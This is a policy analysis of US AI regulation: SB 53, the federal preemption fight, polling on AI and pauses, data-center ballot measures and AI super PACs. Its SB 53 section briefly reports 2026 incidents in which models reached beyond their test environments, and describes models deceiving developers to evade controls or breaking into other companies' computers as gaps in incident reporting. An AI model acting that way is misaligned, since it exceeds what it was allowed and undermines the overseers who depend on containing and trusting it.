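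It's hard to show that SB 53 has changed any developer's behavior. According to the law itself, the major companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a published framework isn't evidence that the law had an effect. The law could still matter by stopping a company from abandoning its framework under competitive pressure. To detect that, a researcher would have to find a company that wanted to drop a safeguard but kept it for legal reasons, and companies seldom announce this.

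The incidents of summer 2026, in which models from several companies reached beyond their test environments, suggest that SB 53's reporting rule leaves out a lot. The law defines four kinds of reportable incident. Two require a death or injury, and a third requires more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. A model could break into another company's computers without meeting any of these definitions. SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any unrequested model behavior that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

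Enforcement also needs money. Before the September amendments, California's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it couldn't absorb the cost. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, so readers may learn how many incidents there were without learning which companies had them.

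## The fight over federal law overriding state AI laws

A company that can't stop an AI law in California or New York can ask Congress to override it. One federal law could override AI laws in all 50 states, but opponents can block such a preemption bill at any stage of the legislative process. Since May 2025, supporters of preemption have tried adding it to two must-pass bills. They have also tried an executive order, a White House framework, a proposed agency statement and a bipartisan House bill. By early December 2026, none of these efforts had produced a federal statute or court ruling that overrode a state AI law.

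### One standard or fifty

Companies that operate nationwide say they need one set of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made this case on 1 December. He pointed to online safety rules that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. States may also define AI products differently. He thinks small businesses would suffer most and some would withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult.

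CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws slow adoption less than CCIA assumes, the extra revenue would be smaller. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

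Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI safety bill failed after the White House objected, told the same panel that states had acted because Congress hadn't. States can try different rules, and Congress can copy the ones that work. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but let states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. He would rely on ordinary conflict preemption, under which courts set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one.

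Butler's answer doesn't address Schruers's worry that two states' laws could conflict. So far, that problem is fairly mild for frontier developers, because New York borrowed much of its law from California's. The case for one standard is stronger for a small company selling AI products in many states than for the handful of companies that train frontier models.

### The ten-year moratorium

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, suggested halting state AI regulation at a hearing in May 2025. House Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. This kind of budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so supporters did not need the 60 votes required to end a filibuster.

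The Senate's Byrd Rule confines budget reconciliation bills to measures that affect the budget, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money for AI and broadband. That gave senators who didn't care about AI a reason to worry about rural internet. Opponents warned that states that regulated AI would put at risk the whole $42 billion federal broadband program, known as BEAD, as well as $500 million in new funding (Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025)). They may have overstated the danger, since Insurance Journal (2025) describes the Senate version as restricting access only to the new $500 million fund.

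The moratorium's opponents had little else in common. Most Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Congress against it. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reports that AI safety advocates also opposed it and that parents whose children had died appealed to lawmakers to remove it. MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* reports that more than 260 state lawmakers sent a letter against it. Republican attorneys general also objected, as did conservative populists who distrust the big technology companies, such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

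Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's loudest Republican critic, but over the last weekend of June she made a deal with Cruz. It cut the moratorium to five years for states that wanted the new money and exempted some kinds of law, but only if they didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Advocacy groups told Blackburn's office and the public that Tennessee could lose its protections for children and artists because of this loophole.

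On Monday 30 June she abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins in introducing an amendment to remove the moratorium. Deseret News' *Senate rescinds AI ban* (2025) reports that this surprised some of her Republican colleagues. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, with even Cruz voting for it.

### What 99 to 1 hides

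A weaker version of the moratorium might well have passed, despite the wide margin of the final vote. Andrews writes in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Cruz–Blackburn version had momentum until Blackburn withdrew. Republicans held 53 seats, so even if all 47 Democrats voted to remove the moratorium, they needed four Republicans to join them. Blackburn and Collins were two of those four.

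Once the amendment was certain to pass, other Republicans had little reason to defend an unpopular provision. By then the Senate had taken at least 45 votes in the session without adopting any other amendment, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Republicans had been voting together to protect the bill, but they gave up this provision. They also had few votes to spare, and the bill passed later that day by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie (Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep the moratorium.

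Blackburn is the only senator whose change of position is well documented. She had a deal on Sunday, the groups attacked its wording, and on Monday she dropped it, later citing "problems with the language". PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* quotes Cruz as saying that "outside interests" had opposed the deal. His account supports the groups' claim to have influenced her, though he had his own reasons to blame outsiders. He listed China, Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader among the moratorium's enemies and left out the Republican governors. The groups also only had to return Blackburn to a position she had held a few days earlier, which is easier than converting an opponent.

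There is only a general explanation for the other Republicans' opposition. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some valued their own states' AI laws and some objected to putting internet grants at risk. Governors were well placed to make both points, since they sign the laws and their states receive the money. AI safety groups were on the winning side, but the arguments that seem to have worked were about children, artists and broadband. The moratorium probably would have failed even without the safety groups, given how many Republican officials opposed it, though the vote alone cannot confirm this.

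### Attempts without a new law

Supporters of preemption tried again within five months. Mitchell (2025) reported in *Moratorium on state AI regulation reemerges* that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led an effort in November 2025 to add a moratorium to the annual defense bill. Trump publicly backed the idea. House Republican leaders dropped it in early December because it faced strong opposition in both chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *IVF, China, and housing*. This time opponents won before any recorded vote.

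Trump responded on 11 December with Executive Order 14365, which tries to discourage state AI laws with lawsuits and funding conditions. The order doesn't itself invalidate any state law (Mondaq, *March 2026*, 2026), and state laws stay in force until a court blocks them (Farmer, *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, 2026). It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, partly on the ground that their laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to BEAD broadband money not needed for building networks, which Mondaq puts at roughly $21 billion.

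States responded differently to the pressure. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order. In Utah, Fiefia's bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader, calling the bill "unfixable". Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

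Colorado's case is harder to interpret. Its law on discrimination by AI systems was the only state law the order named. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court, and the state replaced it before any judge ruled. The lawsuits may have sped up the replacement, but local businesses were already pressing for changes.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework could not change the law without an act of Congress. Schruers welcomed it, and EPIC called it "light on protection".

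The order had also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state AI rules. The theory is that a state may be forcing developers to deceive consumers, which federal law forbids, if it makes them alter truthful outputs to reduce bias. The FTC's statement was due by 11 March. On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft, in which it claims that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Colorado had replaced that law seven weeks earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC told the FTC it had no authority to preempt state law. No court has settled the question.

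### The FRONTIER Act

By mid-2026, some supporters of preemption were offering federal rules in exchange for it. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan compromise even with the whole federal government involved. On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would impose duties on frontier developers and, for three years, bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*).

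The offer divided people who had opposed the moratorium. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that the technology industry would use the clause in court to strike down state measures. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written. He wanted Congress to fix the bill rather than abandon it.

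Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption and introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer's duties increase with its revenue and AI spending. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an outside audit every year. The very largest would also have to pay a federally licensed verifier for continuing checks. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. Provisional orders would expire after 45 days and final ones after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding.

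Most violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million each per day, whereas California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the federal duties.

In return, Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, so the bar would cover existing laws despite the word "new". States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and protections for minors. The bar was narrower than in the June draft but apparently permanent, since the July summary doesn't mention the draft's three-year limit.

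Those exceptions matter politically because they protect much of what governors and parents had defended in 2025. The state laws most at risk of being overridden are the ones AI safety groups care about, and some of those groups might accept losing them if the federal rules were strong enough. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent AI audits, said the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" should inspire confidence.

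### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November 2026, just over two weeks after Democrats won Congress, Trahan released an outline that changes the bargain to floor preemption, under which federal law replaces weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones alone. For example, if federal law required large frontier developers to undergo an outside audit once a year, a state could still require one every six months.

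| Version | What happens to the six-month rule |
|---|---|
| June draft | Probably blocked for three years |
| July bill | Blocked, with no stated end date |
| November outline | Survives, because it is stricter than the federal rule |

Real laws will be harder to rank. A state might require two audits a year but let developers choose any auditor, while the federal law requires one audit by an approved firm. It isn't obvious which is more protective, and a court could spend years deciding. Trahan hasn't released the full text, which might specify who decides and by what test.

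Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In November, Obernolte hoped the House would pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by then has to start again.

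The year-end defense bill is another possible vehicle for preemption, as it was in 2025. In early December, it was still unconfirmed whether the final text would include preemption. Lau and colleagues describe lawmakers trying to attach four bills to the defense bill, all of them about chip exports.

### What a veto can win

Blocking the moratorium in 2025 gave the states time to legislate. California and New York signed their frontier laws later that year, and Illinois followed with its audit bill in 2026. The offers from Washington also improved. In 2025 states were asked to give up their AI laws for almost nothing in return, but by July 2026 the House bill included audits, penalties and emergency powers. Growing state law probably gave companies a reason to bargain, but Bullock attributes the wider change of mood in Washington to the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced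 in April 2026.

A blocking coalition also has to keep winning. A hypothetical 90% chance of defeating each attempt would give it only a 59% chance of defeating five in a row. Its members have to watch for preemption language added late to unrelated bills, and a single loss could be hard to reverse because restoring the states' powers would take another act of Congress.

The members of the 2025 coalition could also win without agreeing on what federal law should contain, because they only had to oppose the same clause. Sanders could do so to defend the rights of Republican governors, parents to defend child-safety laws, and safety groups to protect future rules on frontier models. A federal statute would force them to choose how strict the audits should be, who enforces them and which state powers to give up, and each choice could drive away part of the coalition. Cantwell said on the night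 of the vote that removing the moratorium would allow work on a national framework, but Congress still hadn't passed one seventeen months later.

Floor preemption would keep more of the old coalition together, but it would give companies little of the uniformity they want. Large technology companies could then focus on blocking a bill, as governors and parents did in 2025. They would need 41 senators or a veto from a president who has demanded "One Rulebook". Even if they succeeded, they would still have to obey the state laws they had spent two years trying to override.

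## Turning public opinion into pressure

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but Congress has yet to pass a law that would slow it down. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of adults called the pace "too fast" and 8% called it "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

Public opinion turns into policy in four steps: people hold a view firmly enough to keep it after hearing counterarguments, it affects how they vote, politicians learn about it, and someone presents those politicians with a specific choice. AI campaigners have had trouble with all four, though much less over data centers than over AI models.

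### What people say they want

Support for regulation in general is broad. In the same AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. Polls commissioned by advocacy groups invite suspicion, but the 81% that the Alliance for Secure AI reported for its own question is in line with these figures.

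Opinion on a pause is less settled. Two polls in September 2026 produced very different results.

| | Data for Progress | Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm | Public First, a London research firm, for the news organization Politico |
| When | Published in early September | 13–15 September |
| Sample | More than 1,300 likely US voters | 2,064 US adults |
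| The choice | Support or oppose a proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently | AI is advanced enough and further work needs a pause, or work on stronger models should go on because of the benefits |
| For a pause | 68% | 48% |
| Against | 25% | 31% |
| Unsure | About 7% | 22% |

The first set of figures comes from Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, and the second from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The choices are close paraphrases. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the Politico poll, describes both options.

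Data for Progress described a bill and asked whether people supported it. Politico's poll also gave respondents a reason for the opposing view, the benefits of stronger models, and found support 20 points lower. Some of that gap comes from people who had no opinion. Among those who chose a side, support was 73% in the first poll and 61% in the second, still a 12-point difference. The samples also differ, and likely voters tend to have firmer views than adults in general. Timing should have raised support in Politico's poll, because its interviews took place after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. The difference in wording is probably the main reason for the gap.

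A pause bill might therefore start with about 68% support and fall toward 48% once opponents campaigned against it. Neither poll measured support for a ban on superintelligence alone. Data for Progress asked about the ban and the pause in one question, so people who wanted only one had to accept or reject both.

Public opinion looks similar in other countries. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Britain, Germany and France, and support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51%.

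Polls on extinction vary even more, mostly because they ask about different levels of risk. Quinnipiac found 73% of people concerned about a possible threat to human survival. In Politico's poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 37% called the risk significant or the outcome almost certain. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a similar result from an October poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, in which 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction. The answers agree fairly well when the questions ask about a similar level of risk, so a campaigner who quotes 73% and an opponent who quotes 33% may be describing the same public opinion.

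Support for a halt looks weakest when the argument turns to China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, taken on 16–18 September. Respondents preferred slowing AI down to stopping it altogether, which very few wanted, yet most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was moving too fast, so some people must hold both views. They could go either way on a pause, depending on which view a campaign brought to mind.

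### Which worries are widest, and which messages work

The ABC and *Post* poll, which Ipsos conducted, also asked about less dramatic dangers. Hacking ranked first, with 73% of adults seeing a high risk that AI would break into secure computer systems. 65% saw a high risk of job losses, and 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions. Majorities in both parties rated hacking and job losses a high risk. The parties differed more on extinction, which 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans rated a high risk, and on economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats and only 36% of Republicans did.

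These numbers measure what people already fear. They give an advocate looking for Republican votes some reason to open with hacking rather than extinction, but a message that repeats a common fear may change nobody's mind. To learn which messages persuade people, researchers have to show different ones to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' answers afterwards.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns about AI. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate problems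 such as bias and misinformation, which participants still found more concerning overall. This is fairly good evidence against the complaint, though the experiments measured worry rather than votes and took place before the AI agent incidents of 2026.

A campaign's message also affects which policies people ask for. Someone worried about hacking may be satisfied with better security standards, and someone worried about losing a job may want retraining. Neither demand leads naturally to a pause, so a campaign for a pause that focuses on the most popular fear may build support for a different policy.

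### What the exit poll measured

In NBC's exit poll of 3 November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* splits this into 23% who said crucial and 33% who said major. NDTV Profit adds that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good.

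The 56% figure is evidence that voters had noticed the issue, but it overstates how much AI weighed in their decisions. Interviewers named the issue and asked voters to rate it, so someone who hadn't thought about AI all year could still say it mattered. Voters could also call it a major factor without ranking anything else lower. The figure looks modest next to those for other issues. About nine in ten voters said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor, and CBS News (2026) reports about the same share for government corruption.

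The question also combined two subjects, AI and data centers, so someone angry about their electricity bill and someone afraid of superintelligence could both answer "crucial". News organizations described the result differently. Nazzaro and Frazin reported it as a result about data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) referred to "AI data centers", while Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that about a quarter of voters had called AI crucial.

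The NBC, CBS and Associated Press figures appear to come from the same survey, so they probably don't confirm one another. According to a Reuters account in The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*, a single firm, SSRS, ran the exit polls for a consortium that included the major networks and the AP.

Asking voters to pick their single most important issue forces them to choose, and here AI is missing from the results. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives CNN's early figures:

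| Most important issue | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Economy | 39% |
| Democracy | 32% |
| Immigration | 14% |
| Health care | 8% |
| Foreign policy | 4% |
| Crime | 3% |

These percentages add up to exactly 100%, so the pollsters almost certainly left AI off the list, and its absence doesn't show how much voters care about it. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin before the election is a better comparison. It found strong opposition to data centers, but voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

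Most Republicans told exit pollsters that they opposed a new data center in their area, but most of these opponents voted for Republican candidates even though Trump had championed the facilities. Their opposition was real, but it did not decide their vote. Most opponents of data centers overall voted for Democrats.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), written by survey researchers, argues that the issue moved votes. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centers favored the local Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and opposition was still associated with Democratic support after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This suggests an effect, but the cause could run the other way. Trump praised data centers and Democrats attacked them all year, so some people may have turned against data centers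 because they already disliked Trump. A stronger test would ask people to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates, with positions on AI, prices and immigration varied at random, and measure how often the AI position changed their choice.

Voters who care about AI also need to know which candidate agrees with them. In March 2026, NBC asked 1,000 registered voters which party handled AI better. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports that 20% said Republicans and 19% said Democrats, while a third said neither was doing a good job. In October, AP-NORC still found that few people thought either party had an advantage on AI, though by November the parties had diverged on data centers.

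### How politicians find out

Legislators often don't know what their constituents think about a particular bill. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), by Daniel Butler and David Nickerson, describes an experiment that tested whether telling them changes how they vote. Butler and Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about spending proposals that the governor was about to put to a special session in 2008. They then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

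The experiment is encouraging for campaigners because it suggests that some legislators ignore public opinion only because they lack information. The result may not fully apply to Congress. New Mexico's legislators were unpaid and had little staff, whereas a senator can hire a pollster. Members of Congress may also care more about the president's wishes or their party's position than about a survey.

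Most AI polling is poorly suited to putting pressure on individual members of Congress. A House Republican from rural Ohio can't tell from a national figure of 86% how people in her district feel about outside audits. Supporters of a safety bill would need the votes of about 30 House Republicans to override a veto. Polling 400 people in a district, roughly the size of the New Mexico survey, would give its member a figure accurate to within about five points, and covering 30 districts would take 12,000 interviews. A campaign that asked a slanted question would waste the effort, because the member's own pollster could ask a fairer one.

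Politicians learned without an experiment that data centers could lose them votes. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee warned that data centers were an "anchor" around the neck of Ohio's Jon Husted. Governor Greg Abbott, who had promised to make Texas the "epicenter of AI development", later said the state would stop issuing new data center permits. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, told voters that the pause existed "in name only" and beat him.

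After the election, the exit poll became a source of pressure. Lau and colleagues cited it when they wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, and Crowell & Moring put the 56% figure near the top of its guide to the new Congress. Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective told *NDTV Profit*'s syndicated report that members would fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they feared industry money. If members believe him, the figure can still influence their votes even though it exaggerates how much voters care about AI. Its influence will shrink once members' own pollsters ask separately about electricity bills and frontier models.

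### Forty votes against data centers

Local ballot measures let people vote on an AI issue by itself, whereas in a congressional race they have to weigh it along with everything else a candidate stands for. In Trenton, Ohio, a Republican could vote to ban large data centers and still vote for every Republican on the ballot. The ban passed with 80% of the vote. These local votes are the clearest example so far of citizens using elections to act directly on the AI industry.

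The published counts seem to conflict, largely because reporters wrote at different times. Late on election night, News From The States' *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026) reported that 33 restrictive measures had passed or were ahead, with about a dozen uncounted. By early the next morning, Engadget reported 33 passed, six more likely to pass, one defeated and five without results, for a total of 45. Both outlets used *Data Centers on the Ballot*, a tracker from the polling firm Redbud Consulting. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives the firm's later figures of 44 wins for restrictions and one loss. The correct count is therefore "over 40", since "33 of 45" was based on partial results.

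The election encyclopedia Ballotpedia counted 41 contests rather than 45. Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) reports that voters sided with limits in 40 of them. Both trackers found 21 contests in Ohio, so they must differ over a few measures elsewhere. Both also count a "no" to a question that favored data centers as a vote for limits, a rule stated in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Sorting Bonatesta's list by what each vote did makes the results look less lopsided than 40 to 1.

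| What voters did | Contests |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, mostly on large facilities | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Rejected a rezoning, a site or terms for a developer | 6 |
| Opposed data centers in a non-binding vote | 9 |
| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

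In about half of the 40 contests, voters neither banned construction nor halted all planned facilities, although Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) says they did one or the other everywhere but Harwood. Nine of the votes were not legally binding, though a council that ignores an 80% vote takes an obvious risk.

Ohio voters have removed local officials for supporting data centers, one of the few cases anywhere of politicians losing office so directly over AI. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Piqua recalled three city commissioners, each with at least 70% of the vote, and that Urbana recalled its mayor with 73%.

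The campaigns needed organization as well as anger. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, according to *Mother Jones*. In Ohio, a coalition of lawyers and residents helped more than a dozen communities write their measures. One opposition group, Data Center Resistance, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in reporting a large gap, but if the figure is even roughly right, the companies' spending could not overcome public opposition when voters decided the question directly.

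Most people who voted for limits were probably acting on local concerns rather than trying to slow AI research. WVXU's environment reporter, Isabel Nissley, heard complaints about rising electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. Opponents of local data centers gave similar reasons in their own words in the August survey in *Talking Points Memo*. Of their answers, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or the industry, and 10% utility costs.

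Opposition to data centers does overlap with concern about AI itself. CBS News found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose data centers, while those who expect benefits are more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, attributes the opposition partly to fear of being replaced by AI. He may be right about some voters, but his group gains if legislators believe this about most of them. A developer that paid for its own power plant and used little water would address many residents' objections without changing its models.

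### Fewer data centers, or data centers elsewhere

The new rules mainly affect future projects. State law often protects projects that already have permits. In Ohio, which has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, WVXU expects most of those with permits to proceed. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written by law-firm authors for developers and investors, explains that many of the bans apply only to facilities drawing more than 25 megawatts. That threshold exempts ordinary data centers but blocks the huge campuses AI companies want.

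The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that imposes a ten-year ban on facilities using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can reverse it. Maine's moratoria, by contrast, end after six months unless someone renews them.

It's too early to measure the effect on computing capacity. A *National Law Review* article argues that demand remains strong but that new capacity will become slower and harder to build, which would raise rents at existing sites. Analysts quoted by *The Free Press Journal* expect some projects to move to other states. The November votes will most likely delay some construction and move more of it elsewhere, since a company refused by one town can usually try another. The total amount built would fall only if refusals spread faster than developers could find willing places with enough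 electricity.

A state government could do much more than a town. GLJ Research estimates that Texas accounts for about a quarter of the US data center capacity due by 2030, and Hinojosa has promised a moratorium there. Abbott announced his own halt, but the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits afterward. In Ohio, the group Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment against large data centers. A similar proposal failed to reach the ballot in 2026.

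Even a national shortage of computing power would be an imprecise way to make AI safer. Companies might train fewer frontier models, or they might keep training them and cut back on services for customers. Zoning rules also don't require safety tests or incident reports.

### The choice before Congress

Congress has begun to respond to public anger over data centers, the part of the anger about AI that is easiest to address. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Crowell & Moring says the bill would change federal permitting and direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to protect electricity customers from costs that data centers create. The bill dates from September, so it was not a response to the election. But senators who support it can now tell voters that they acted on data centers, even though the bill imposes no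 requirements on AI companies' models.

Voters who want audits, a pause or a ban on superintelligence have more bills to follow but less to judge their senators by. The best-known Senate vote on AI, the 2025 vote to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, doesn't help them because 99 senators voted the same way. To show voters which senators disagree with them, a bill's sponsor has to force a recorded vote on a contested measure and be willing to lose it.

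## Spending money on candidates

Donors who don't expect voters to punish a legislator over AI can pay for advertisements that attack her on other issues. In the 2026 elections, two networks of super PACs spent a combined total of about $64 million for and against candidates for Congress. Leading the Future sought lighter AI rules, while Public First sought stricter ones.

### The model from crypto

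Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies set up. Fairshake spent nearly $200 million on the 2024 elections, according to newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική*.

A super PAC of this kind first raises far more money than it needs for any one race and publicizes the total. Legislators who are considering introducing a bill the donors dislike then know that their next opponent could have millions of dollars in support. The super PAC picks one or two critics and spends heavily to defeat them, preferably in a primary, where turnout is low and party labels don't help voters choose. Much of the remaining money goes to friendly candidates in both parties, including many who would win without help, because they may stay in office for years and take calls from lobbyists.

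The advertisements don't need to mention the donors' issue, because the warning about it is meant for politicians. Fairshake's advertisements typically left out cryptocurrency, according to Citation Needed, a site run by the writer Molly White. The AI networks' advertisements often left out AI. ArcaMax quotes one telling Utah Republicans that Trump had said Celeste Maloy "will never let you down", and another praising Oregon's Val Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma". Public First backed Maloy, and Leading the Future backed Hoyle.

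Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who lost his Senate seat in 2024. But Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that year and Brown lost by fewer than four, so Brown might well have lost without Fairshake's spending. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that he ran again in 2026 and won, even though the crypto industry spent $64 million against him. Fairshake's reputation was still useful until then. In July 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of crypto token.

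Before the first AI advertisements ran, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) pointed to a weakness in copying Fairshake. Few Americans own cryptocurrency, so most had no strong feelings about people who wanted to regulate it. Many more were already angry about AI, so an attack paid for by the AI industry might make its target more popular.

### The networks and their donors

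Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to promote a single federal framework that would override stricter state AI laws. It passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began running advertisements for supporters of data centers in mid-October 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* reports that the network shares a strategist with Fairshake.

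Nearly all the money came from a few donors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The network also has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, started Public First later in 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Public First also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. Carson told NOTUS that he would rather have $50 million and most of the public on his side than $100 million and little public support.

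Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and several of his employees gave six-figure sums, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the super PAC's non-profit parent, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic itself.

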